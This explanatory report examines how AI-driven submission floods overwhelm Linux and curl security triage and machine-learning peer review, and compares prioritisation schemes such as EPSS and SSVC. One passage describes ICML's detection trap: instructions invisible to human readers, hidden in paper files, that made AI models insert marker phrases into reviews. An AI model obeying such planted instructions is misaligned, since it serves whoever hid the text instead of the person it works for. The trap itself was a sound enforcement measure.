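The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones, has a private mailing list for security bugs. Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps run the list, wrote in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in April that it had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That rose to perhaps ten a week over the following year, and Tarreau attributed the whole increase to "AI slop". Since the start of 2026, the list had received five to ten reports a day, or 35 to 70 a week. Most of these were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

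Tarreau also said that the list was now getting duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* says that in May Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of the duplicates.

Secrecy makes the duplication worse, because reporters can't see one another's reports. At a conference that month, Torvalds argued that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret" (quoted in Adventures in Nodeland, *Triaging the AI Horde*, 2026). If three researchers can find a bug in the same week with the same tool, an attacker probably can too.

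The Linux kernel project adopted this reasoning in its reporting rules and expanded them in November. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that fixes for bugs found with AI now go through the public patch process. The report and the reproducer go privately to the maintainers of the affected code, and the public description leaves out how to exploit the bug. According to the rules, bugs found with AI surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day". Reporters must also provide a reproducer, and should doubt their finding if the reproducer doesn't work.

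curl and the kernel have therefore drawn the line in different places. curl decides what to make public by how serious the flaw is, and the kernel by how people found it. The kernel's rule gives attackers less help, because they see the fix but not the working demonstration. curl's rule lets outsiders help with the assessment, which is the part that its maintainers have found so tiring.

Maintainers of other projects spend much of their time on reports outside their project's scope. In Adventures in Nodeland, a maintainer of the JavaScript platform Node.js describes getting 20 to 40 reports a week, including three to five duplicates. Almost all are AI-written, and the maintainer usually has to explain to "an AI on the other side" that, in effect, the software was never meant to prevent the reported behaviour. The maintainer uses AI to help write these replies, and has become much stricter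 after wrongly accepting some reports.

By November, Torvalds thought the flood of AI-prompted Linux patches might have peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* notes that AI-written fixes had come to outnumber bug reports in one part of the kernel. A fix is more useful to a maintainer than a bare report, but somebody still has to review it.

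### Found, reported and fixed

The largest public record of AI-found flaws comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models so they can find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and lists many of the results in a public ledger.

By 2 November, Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings, of which the ledger listed 7,349. Removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings leaves 5,276. Of these, the ledger marked 217 as fixed, another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, and 193 were waiting to be sent (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). VulnCheck, which did the analysis, pointed out that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes.

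These figures make the gap look somewhat wider than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared them with Anthropic's dashboard, which counted 629 findings that maintainers had patched, whether or not they had replied to the report. That is 12% of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported to 680 projects, compared with 4% for the ledger's 217 fixes. VulnCheck has also traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's number of fixes. More than half of the listed findings were added after 8 September, so many maintainers had had only a few weeks to fix them. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search for flaws in open-source code, so neither is disinterested.

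Even on the more favorable count, maintainers had patched only one in eight reported findings. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that a report might take a maintainer two to eight hours they hadn't planned for. At that rate, the 4,866 reports would need between 9,700 and 39,000 hours, or roughly five to twenty years of full-time work for one person. The work is spread over hundreds of projects, and some can manage their share, but a project whose only maintainer works on it at weekends could take months to get through its reports.

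In October, Anthropic had over 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company remains "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check them. Anthropic had already sent almost 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything. OSS Scanner sends unchecked reports to any project that signs up, so maintainers get findings sooner but have to check them themselves.

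Anthropic's reported accuracy is a poor measure of how much of this work is worthwhile. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the findings and judged 94.2% valid. But Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if it is a duplicate or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. By a similar standard, about 91% of the 45 findings sent to curl would count as valid, even though curl accepted only five as vulnerabilities.

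Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* by Krebs on Security (October 2026). The patches that Anthropic counted in open-source projects average about 90 a month. The comparison is rough, because Microsoft's total covers flaws from every source and Anthropic's covers only those it reported. Microsoft also owns its code, employs the people who know it, and can move them from other work when findings pile up, so it doesn't have to persuade volunteers to read a stranger's email.

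The gap between finding flaws with AI and fixing them depends heavily on whether the people receiving the findings have the time and money to act on them. Microsoft's total still doesn't show that it has caught up, because that depends on how many flaws it has found but not yet fixed.

### Are users safer?

The hopeful reading is that the flaws were already there, and each one a maintainer fixes is one fewer for an attacker to find. Stenberg accepts this even in his gloomiest post, where he writes that "curl becomes a better product" with every fix. He has also passed on a suggestion that the flood of reports may level off within a few years, as happened with fuzzing, an older technique of feeding a program random input until it breaks. He doesn't commit to that prediction, because the tools keep improving and programmers keep adding new bugs.

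This reading is most convincing for serious flaws. Few people would say that curl's users were better off before Anthropic found the one in September. The reading is weaker for the low-severity findings that make up most of curl's load, because many of them were never likely to hurt anyone. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 CVEs it traced to Anthropic (0.45%), compared with about 1.4% of all flaws, a rate that would have meant about six. These numbers are small, and the low rate could also mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers got to them.

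Fixing a flaw also reveals it to attackers. They can compare the old code with the new, work out the mistake and attack people who haven't updated. AI makes this quicker. In April Stenberg warned that attackers could use the same tools to find many of the same problems before projects had time to fix them, and that users would then take even longer to install the new versions. Keeping a flaw secret doesn't help much if attackers can find it anyway, so the best protection is a quick fix that users install quickly. Maintainers control only how quickly the fix is written, and at curl that depends on seven people.

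In May, Stenberg asked companies that use curl to buy support contracts so the project could hire more developers. He added that he had "no illusions" that anything significant would change.

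## What does overload do to scientific peer review?

Peer review also runs mostly on volunteers, but the effects of overload are harder to see than in software maintenance. A maintainer can often check whether a flaw is real by running the code, whereas competent reviewers often disagree about whether a paper is sound, new and worth publishing.

### Who reads a paper

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes how *Organization Science*, a management journal, handles submissions. A managing editor first checks each manuscript for plagiarism and other obvious problems. A deputy editor who knows the general area then decides whether it deserves review and picks a senior editor closer to the topic. The senior editor can reject it or send it to outside reviewers, who write reports and recommend a decision. An editor then makes the decision. The journal triages manuscripts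 by rejecting some without outside review. These desk rejections use editors' time but not reviewers' time.

Computer scientists publish much of their work through conferences. Program chairs run the review process, area chairs each oversee a batch of papers, and at least three reviewers usually read each paper. Authors can answer the reviews in a rebuttal, and reviewers may then change their scores.

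An overloaded journal can accept longer delays instead of lowering its standards, as *Fighting Fire with Fire* points out, but a conference has a fixed date. Unless it finds more reviewers or turns papers away, it has to give each paper less attention.

### From 19,525 papers to more than 40,000

ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting. According to ICLR, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. The conference accepted 5,355 papers and reports an acceptance rate of 27.4%, calculated over all submissions. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers and the organisers desk-rejected 779, so the rate among papers that reached a decision was 39%.

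The next round, ICLR 2027, was more than twice as large. By 6 November 2026, 40,458 submissions had public ratings, based on 125,048 reviews. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that these reviews took 188 working years, at three hours each.

Two other large machine-learning conferences have also grown. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 involved over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. Gartenberg and colleagues note that NeurIPS received 75% more submissions in 2025 than in 2023.

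Growth in journal submissions has recently sped up. ScholarOne, which many journals use to handle manuscripts, received 3.86 million submissions in 2025, 7% more than the year before. In the first quarter of 2026, submissions were 33% higher than a year earlier. *The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026) reports these figures for Silverchair, the company behind ScholarOne. Editors now reject 2.49 manuscripts without peer review for each one they accept, up from 1.69 in 2022. *Science* and *Science Advances* together received over 50,000 submissions in 2025, according to CORDIS's *The truth about getting published in science*.

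### Finding enough reviewers

ASE, a software engineering conference, more than doubled its main committee between 2020 and 2025, from 148 members to 326, but submissions rose faster, from 408 to 1,136. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (Parra, Haiduc and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, with three reviews per paper, the average load rose from 8.3 papers per member to 10.5. Many members also sit on other committees.

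Journals have to ask for each review separately, and researchers often refuse. Bogner and Verdecchia surveyed 120 reviewers, most of them senior academics, for *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026). At least 73 had turned down three or more journal invitations in the past year, while the typical respondent had turned down only one or two from conferences. More than 90% said a heavy workload kept them from writing better reviews, and about half said journals and conferences often sent them papers too far from their expertise. Bogner and Verdecchia cite earlier research that found refusals increasing, but their own survey covers one year and can't show a trend.

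*Organization Science* coped with overload by increasing its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. This kept the load per reviewer roughly steady, but some deputy editors still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

Other journals don't have enough reviewers. In December 2026, Turner published a rejection letter for a paper on software practices in bioinformatics (*Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, 2026). The journal, which Turner doesn't name, had rejected the paper without review, explaining that submissions had risen sharply and that "our current reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace". Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for another journal in six months and was still turning down more requests than ever.

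Nobody had found anything wrong with Turner's paper. The journal shortened its queue much as NIST did with its "Not Scheduled" label, but if the team submits the paper elsewhere, another journal will have to find reviewers for it.

### How much of the growth comes from AI?

Submissions were rising long before researchers could use chatbots to write drafts, partly because universities reward publication. In *Flooded Gateways* (2026), Samsun Knight estimates that submissions to the AI conference ICLR grew by 25% a year before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and by 59% a year afterwards (summarised in Wang, Li and colleagues, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, 2026). The acceleration fits the idea that AI makes papers easier to write, but ChatGPT also drew people and money into AI research, so ICLR would probably have received more papers even if nobody had used AI to write them.

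ICLR 2027 had about 14,000 more papers than the trend from 2023 to 2025 would predict, but Arbuzov and colleagues say they have no data to test whether AI tools were the reason.

Submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* allow a cleaner comparison. Gartenberg and colleagues, the journal's AI task force, examined all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. ChatGPT was already available for a year of the earlier period, so the full increase since its release may be larger. During the COVID-19 pandemic, submissions had risen by about 20%.

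The team also ran each abstract through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text AI has written. The number of submissions with little or no AI text fell after ChatGPT's release, so all the growth came from those with more AI text. Some of these authors used AI to write papers they would have submitted anyway, so AI may not have caused the whole increase.

AI seems to have strengthened an old incentive to publish more. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their publications in selected journals, and some schools then published much more in those journals. After ChatGPT arrived, these schools increased their submissions to *Organization Science* more than similar schools did. The extra papers contained AI text, and there was no comparable increase in human-written ones. Gartenberg and colleagues caution that a school's response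 to the ranking is a rough measure of the pressure to publish.

Evidence on individual researchers is more disputed. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. They left out core AI research to avoid counting that field's own growth. They counted an author as an AI user from the first month a detector flagged one of the author's abstracts. Wang and colleagues report that adopting AI was associated with 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN, three large preprint sites.

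Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, objected that this way of dating adoption can create an increase by itself. By definition, an author has no flagged papers before the first flag. A month with few papers is more likely to have no flagged ones, so the period before adoption looks unproductive even if the flags are random. They found the same pattern when they assigned flags at random, and again in data from before ChatGPT.

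Kusumegi's team replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) with four other methods that avoid the dating problem. AI users still produced more papers under all four, and the same methods showed no effect in data from before ChatGPT. So AI users probably do write more papers, but the original percentages may still be too high, and productive researchers may simply have adopted AI sooner.

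Some of the extra papers add very little. Wang and colleagues describe a check of 3,465 studies based on a large US health survey, which found that 411 were effectively redundant. In a related demonstration, researchers produced three differently worded versions of a paper, each in about two hours, and all three stayed below the warning levels of plagiarism software. ICML's organisers complain of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues say in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that generative AI has made the problem worse. Reviewers may find nothing wrong with any one of these papers, just as curl's maintainers can receive an accurate report of a bug that hardly matters.

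### Good writing as a clue

An editor who handles 250 manuscripts a year can't check every analysis before deciding which manuscripts to send out for review, and good writing is a quick clue to careful work. Good writing, like the length of a side-effect report, should become a weaker clue now that AI can produce it easily, as *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) argues. Knight suggests that this has happened at ICLR, where polished language may no longer help reviewers decide which papers deserve attention.

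AI did not make the writing at *Organization Science* easier to read. By January 2026, the average abstract scored 1.28 standard deviations lower than five years earlier on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on word and sentence length. Abstracts with more AI text had longer words and more jargon, though they used less passive voice and hedged less.

Editors also rejected these papers more often, probably without knowing that AI had written them:

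| AI score of the abstract | Manuscripts since ChatGPT | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The journal invited revisions for about 1 in 32 mostly AI-written manuscripts, compared with about 1 in 8 manuscripts with little or no AI text. So the editors still kept weak papers out, but they had to read more submissions to find a good one.

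These papers may have been weak for reasons other than AI. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps authors whose papers tend to do badly also rely on AI more. The results are partly out of date, because most of the manuscripts were written with older models. If newer models write prose that editors like, weak papers will be harder to pick out.

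An editor can also question authors about their work. In September 2026, an editor-in-chief of the machine-learning journal TMLR invited authors to discuss ten submissions that were headed for desk rejection. Most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their own papers. The editor had already judged these submissions poor, so the result is weak evidence about submissions in general, and few editors have time to interview authors.

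### Two committees, two lists

Peer review was inconsistent before generative AI. In 2021 NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same 882 papers, repeating a test first run in 2014. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of them. This figure understates how much they disagreed about which papers to accept, because a selective conference rejects most papers and many of those rejections are easy to agree on. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree about 23, roughly half the papers each committee accepts are rejected by the other.

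Bogner and Verdecchia quote the organisers' conclusion that about half the accepted papers would change if the process were rerun, the same result as in 2014. This is still much better than chance, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would have only a quarter of their accepted papers in common.

Discussion among reviewers did little to increase agreement between the committees. The correlation between their average scores for the same papers was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers on one committee may persuade each other without getting closer to what another committee would decide.

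### Are decisions getting worse?

No conference has repeated that experiment at the size of ICLR 2027. Arbuzov and colleagues instead estimated the effect of growth from the ratings that reviewers gave before any rebuttal. In their model, each review equals the paper's quality plus a random error. The noise, *v*, is the variance of the errors divided by the variance in quality between papers, and it determines how closely two reviews of the same paper agree:

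correlation between two reviews = 1 / (1 + *v*)

The noise rose from 2.73 in 2023 to 4.21 in 2027, so the correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.19. For each year, Arbuzov and colleagues then simulated a conference that accepted the 32% of papers with the highest average ratings.

| ICLR | Papers with ratings | Correlation between two reviews | Accepted papers that belong in the top 32% | Chance that a top-tenth paper is rejected |
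|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 67.5% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 65.7% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 64.8% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 63.9% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 58.5% | 25% |

Between 2023 and 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before, so the ratings don't support blaming overworked, careless reviewers. The papers' scores moved closer together. Clear votes to accept fell from 12.0% of ratings to 7.8%, and by 2025 six in ten ratings were just above or just below the acceptance threshold. Either more of the papers were middling or reviewers had become reluctant to give high scores, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

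The large drop in 2027 came mostly from changes in how ICLR ran its reviews. The share of accepted papers that belonged on the list fell by 5.4 percentage points in a year, and extra noise accounts for only 0.7 of those points. Papers had about three reviews each instead of nearly four, and reviewers chose from four ratings instead of six, which left many papers tied at the cut-off. The reduction in reviews per paper looks like a direct effect of overload, but the new rating scale may have had other causes.

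These are simulated decisions, and "quality" in the model means whatever independent reviewers would tend to agree on, which may not be scientific merit. Real decisions also come after rebuttals. The noise in *final* ratings shows no clear trend from 2018 to 2025, but Arbuzov and colleagues doubt this means that discussion repairs the damage. When they simulated the usual score changes without giving reviewers any new information, agreement rose but the list of accepted papers got worse. They couldn't test how much reviewers learn from real rebuttals, and they have proposed a replacement for the current system, so they aren't neutral about its faults.

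Knight's study used later citations instead of reviewers' scores. In a sample of 18,787 ICLR submissions, acceptance came to predict a paper's citations less well. Knight suggests that reviewers were spreading their attention over more papers and could rely less on good writing as a clue to quality. Citations are more independent of the review process than reviewers' scores are, but acceptance can still affect them because it brings a paper attention.

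*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) compared ICLR papers built around mathematical proofs with papers built around benchmark tests. It found no clear difference between the two groups in how the link between review scores and later citations changed after ChatGPT's release. This comparison would not detect a decline that affected both groups equally, so the result doesn't contradict Knight's. The study also found that ICLR reviews had become shorter since 2022, as one would expect if reviewers had less time for each paper.

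Together, these studies make it likely that acceptance at ICLR has become a weaker sign of quality, but they don't show how much of the change comes from overload.

### Reviewers use AI too

In late 2025 Pangram analysed 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and estimated that AI had written about 16,000 of them (21%) entirely. More than half showed some sign of AI use. Reviewers were under pressure to review five papers each in two weeks, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*.

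Pangram, which sells the detector, tested it on over 10,000 reviews from 2022. It labelled none as fully AI-written and only 12 as edited by AI, so it rarely mistakes human writing for a machine's. But the label doesn't show whether a reviewer read the paper. Someone who reached a careful judgment and asked AI to write it up could get the same label as someone who only uploaded the file.

ICLR's organisers had the same concern. They ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as fully AI-written, but left the chairs to judge whether those reviews were any good.

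ICML set stricter rules. Some reviewers agreed not to use AI, while others could use it to understand a paper or polish a review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how the organisers caught reviewers who broke the ban. The organisers added an instruction to each paper's file that human readers wouldn't see. It told any AI model to include in its review two phrases chosen at random from a list of 170,000.

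The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. ICML removed the reviews and desk-rejected 497 papers by authors who had nominated 398 of these reviewers in return for having their own work reviewed. Staff checked every flagged review by hand, and the organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

The method is much better at avoiding false accusations than at finding everyone who broke the rule. It mainly catches people who upload a paper to an AI model and paste its answer into the review form. In a post-conference survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI anyway. Among those allowed limited use, 36.5% admitted to at least one prohibited use.

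ICML had assigned some reviewers and papers to the two rules at random, so Dudík could also test whether the rules affected decisions. The choice of rule made almost no difference to scores, acceptances or reviewers' confidence, though reviews under the looser rule were 5.5% to 7% longer. This is reassuring about the choice of policy, but it doesn't show that AI use is harmless, because many reviewers under the ban used AI and many under the looser rule may not have.

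At *Organization Science*, over 30% of reviews now contain some AI text. AI-written reviews discuss theory more and data less than other reviews of the same manuscript. Gartenberg and colleagues found little evidence that AI-written reviews affect editors' decisions, and suspect that editors ignore them and rely on their own judgment or the other reviewers. If so, an AI-written review counts as a completed review without adding much review capacity.

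Reviewers at ICLR are also starting to make the same criticisms. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that the overlap in points raised by reviews of the same paper rose from 12% in 2026 to about 21% in 2027. Scores did not become more consistent over the same period, so reviewers don't seem to agree more about which papers are good. An area chair would normally take an objection more seriously if three reviewers raised it independently, but if all three got it from similar AI models, it may be closer to one opinion than three.

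## How should reviewers decide what to examine first?

ICLR gave every paper about three reviews, regardless of how promising it looked. Most review bodies don't have to give every finding the same attention. They can use risk-based prioritization, which means first reviewing the findings they expect to matter most.

Those could be the likeliest to be real, the most harmful or the quickest to settle. A simple rule combines all three:

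priority = (probability that the finding is real × harm that review would avoid) / review hours

Reviewers can rank findings by the harm they expect to avert per hour of review, then work down the list from the top. If they spent an hour on a lower-ranked finding while a higher-ranked one waited, they could expect to avert more harm by switching. The last finding may not fit into the time left, but that matters little when each finding takes a small part of the total time.

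The formula counts only the harm that review would prevent, so a flaw that could shut down a hospital's computers scores low if the hospital has already replaced the software.

### A hundred hours to spend

Suppose a team has 100 hours and three groups of findings. Each real problem will cause 100 units of harm unless the team reviews it.

| Group | Findings | Chance each is real | Hours each | Expected harm averted per finding | Expected harm averted per hour |
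|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10% | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 200 | 2% | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Reviewing everything would take 550 hours and uncover about nine real problems: four in A, four in B and one in C. With only 100 hours, what reviewers find depends heavily on what they examine first.

| Order of review | What the team reviews | Expected harm averted | Real problems left unread |
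|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, with the groups evenly mixed | about 225 findings from all groups | 164 | 7.4 |
| Likeliest first | 20 findings from A | 200 | 7 |
| Highest value per hour | all 200 findings from B | 400 | 5 |

Reviewing the most likely findings first is only slightly better than reviewing them in the order they arrive, because each finding in A takes as long to review as ten in B. Ranking findings by value per hour of review doubles the harm averted.

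It also leaves 1,040 findings unread, including all 40 in A. Someone who sent in one of those 40 could fairly complain that the team passed it over for reports only a fifth as likely to be real. The team would have to answer that its choice prevented more harm overall.

Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation*, make the same point with two imaginary companies. Scatterco poses 90 units of risk and Millco poses 80, so a regulator that always tackles the highest risk would start with Scatterco. But Scatterco is disorganised and spread over many sites, so spending £5,000 on it reduces its risk by only 20 units, while spending the same amount on Millco reduces its risk by 60.

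Black and Baldwin also warn that a regulator that gives low priority to companies that are hard to change rewards them for being difficult. Dividing by review hours could have a similar effect, since a company could push an embarrassing report down the list by making it slow to check. Black and Baldwin recommend scoring the risk separately from the ease of reducing it, so that the regulator can see when it is trading one for the other.

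### Severity scores and exploit forecasts

The best evidence on how different rankings perform comes from software security. Most of it concerns security teams choosing which known flaws to fix, rather than reviewers choosing which reports to check, but both groups have more items than they have time to handle.

Many teams rank flaws by CVSS severity, which roughly measures the harm part of the rule. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) measures the probability part, much as vigiRank does for drug reactions. Every day, EPSS estimates the chance that each CVE will be exploited in the next 30 days. Its statistical model uses past attacks to identify features associated with exploitation, such as the software's maker, the flaw's age, published attack code and attacks sensors have already detected. The first version used 16 variables so it could run in a spreadsheet, and the third used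 about 1,500.

Scores for severity and for likelihood of exploitation can rank flaws very differently. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about 132,000 flaws that found no clear correlation between the two.

EPSS's developers measure a ranking by its effort (the share of all CVEs that a team following it would fix), coverage (recall) and efficiency (precision). The first two rows below come from Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* (2025), and the third from the company's 2026 figures.

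| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with CVSS 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| Fix the flaws with the highest EPSS scores, for similar coverage | 6% | about 75% | 47% |
| Fix everything with CVSS 9 or more | 14.4% | 40.4% | 9.5% |

Picking half of all flaws at random would cover about half of the exploited ones, so a cutoff of CVSS 7 is only about one and a half times as good as chance. EPSS matches that cutoff's coverage with about an eighth of the work.

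These figures come from Empirical Security, which builds the model and sells services around it. The test counts any exploitation in the following 30 days, which probably includes some continuing attacks that the model's sensors had already detected. Teams still need to know about these attacks, but they are easier to forecast than first attacks, so the figures may overstate how much advance warning EPSS gives.

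Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a further improvement in the version released on 15 June 2026, which scores more than 318,000 CVEs. On a measure where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect ranking gets 1, the new version scored 0.633 and the old one 0.514. The announcement doesn't convert these scores into coverage for a given workload.

### Does EPSS warn early enough?

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favorable test. It checked the EPSS scores of the 1,226 exploited flaws then in CISA's KEV catalog, using only scores from before CISA listed each flaw. Only 19.9% had ever reached a score of 0.5, and 22.4% had no earlier score at all.

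The missing scores are a limitation, but the 0.5 threshold is too strict. Exploitation is rare, so a flaw with a 10% chance of attack in the next month is already far more dangerous than most. According to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which introduced the third version of EPSS, a team that fixed every flaw scoring 0.088 or more would have fixed 7.3% of all CVEs and covered 82% of the exploited ones. Koscinski and colleagues' test would count a flaw with a score of 0.3 as a failure, even though a team using the 0.088 cutoff would have fixed it.

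The two studies also use different lists of exploited flaws. EPSS's developers have evidence of attacks on about 12,000 flaws a month, while the KEV catalog had 1,488 entries in total in January 2026. *KEVology*, which draws on Beardsley's experience of running the catalog at CISA, explains that it is so much shorter because it includes a flaw only if there is a CVE identifier, a workable remedy, evidence of exploitation that satisfies CISA, and some relevance to federal interests. A score can therefore perform well when tested against one list and poorly against the other.

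### Decision trees

The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2019, replaces the score with a decision tree, in which the answers to a few questions lead to an action. In CISA's original version, the questions were whether attackers were exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how badly it would affect the organisation's work and the public's well-being. The four outcomes ranged from "Track" (fixing the flaw on the usual schedule) to "Act" (fixing it as soon as possible).

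On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal civilian agencies to adopt a new tree with four yes-or-no questions:

- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack?
- Would it give them total control of the software, or all the information on the system?

The 16 combinations of answers in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* reduce to six cases:

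| In KEV? | Other answers | Deadline for the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | at least two are yes | 3 days, plus a check for intruders if attackers could gain total control |
| No | all three are yes | 3 days |
| Yes | at most one is yes | 14 days |
| No | exposed, and either automatable or total control | 14 days |
| No | exposed only, or automatable but not exposed | 60 days |
| No | neither exposed nor automatable | next major upgrade |

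An agency can explain any of these deadlines in a sentence, which is harder with a model that has 1,500 variables. But the tree doesn't rank flaws within a category, so an agency with 50 flaws to fix within three days still has to decide where to start. Severity scores often produce ties too. In Koscinski and colleagues' data, 178 flaws had the same CVSS score as the one ranked twentieth.

Someone also has to answer the tree's questions. VulnCheck says that CISA has answered the ones about automation and control for only 45.8% of CVEs. Agencies can work out the rest themselves or save time by buying the answers from VulnCheck or another vendor.

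Koscinski and colleagues compared SSVC, using CISA's original decision tree, with CVSS and EPSS on 600 Microsoft flaws from April to July 2024. Thirteen of the flaws were in the KEV catalog.

| Ranking | Flaws given priority, out of 600 | Exploited flaws among them, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or more | more than 300 | 12 |
| SSVC's top two categories, assuming a medium impact on work and well-being | at most 21 | 13 |
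| EPSS, top three occupied score bands | 4 | 1 |

SSVC's apparent easy win came from a test biased in its favor, because the team used the KEV catalog both to mark flaws as actively exploited and to count successes. EPSS prioritized only four flaws, so it could have caught at most four of the 13. Also, 142 of the 600 flaws had no EPSS score on the day the team collected them.

The results also depended on the assumed impact. When the team rated every flaw's impact on work and well-being as high, SSVC prioritised more than half of the 600, so it will be of little help to an organisation that considers all its systems essential.

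CISA's new tree also takes KEV status as an input, so its speed on flaws already in the catalog doesn't show how well it predicts exploitation. A fairer test would be how soon it would have agencies fix flaws that attackers haven't yet used but later will. Whether an attack can be automated may be a poor predictor of which flaws those are. The security company Tenable found that 61% of the actively exploited flaws in CISA's data were marked as impossible to automate.

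Multiplying EPSS by CVSS doesn't give probability times harm, because CVSS points aren't units of harm. A 9 isn't three times as bad as a 3. The CVSS score also rises when a flaw is easier to exploit, so the product would count ease of attack twice. Neither score includes the hours of work a flaw requires.

### Where the arithmetic fails

The rule needs an estimate of the probability that each finding is real, and these estimates are least reliable for rare problems. In the example, group C comes last because only an estimated 0.1% of its findings are real. If the true figure were 1%, C would be as valuable per hour as B, and at 2% it would be twice as valuable. To check the estimate, the team could spend 25 hours reviewing 100 findings from C, but if the true rate were 1%, it would still have a 37% chance of finding no real problems. It would need to review about 300, using three-quarters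 of its time, before finding none was good evidence that the rate is below 1%.

Experienced staff also make errors of judgment. Black and Baldwin report that some regulators reviewed old assessments and found that their supervisors had routinely overestimated the quality of companies' management and controls by about 30%. One regulator changed its scoring to compensate. Such corrections are possible when similar events happen often, but much harder for disasters that happen once in a generation.

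Expected harm can also be large when the probability of harm is small. Hellsten and colleagues compared scoring systems on a reconstruction of the network involved in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. EPSS scores for such equipment are very low, because criminals can't easily make money by attacking a substation. A team that used EPSS alone would rank a flaw with a 5% chance of causing 100 units of harm above one with a 0.1% chance of causing 10,000. The second should come first if both take the same time to review, because its expected harm is twice as large.

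The forecast period matters too. Hellsten and colleagues converted the 30-day probability, *p*, into a yearly one by assuming that it stays constant:

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(365/30)

If the chance is the same and independent in each 30-day period, a 1% chance over 30 days becomes 11.5% over a year. This assumption has been called naive, but the yearly figure is a useful correction for power stations and factories, where operators may leave old software in place for years.

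Harms also differ in kind. To rank a death, a week of lost hospital appointments and a stolen database against each other, somebody has to decide how much weight each gets. CISA's original tree used a table that rated a flaw's impact as high if it threatened either an essential function or irreversible harm to people, which made the two equally urgent. The 2026 tree leaves out both factors. That makes it easier to apply, but a flaw in a system that pays disability benefits can now get the same deadline as one in a system that books meeting rooms.

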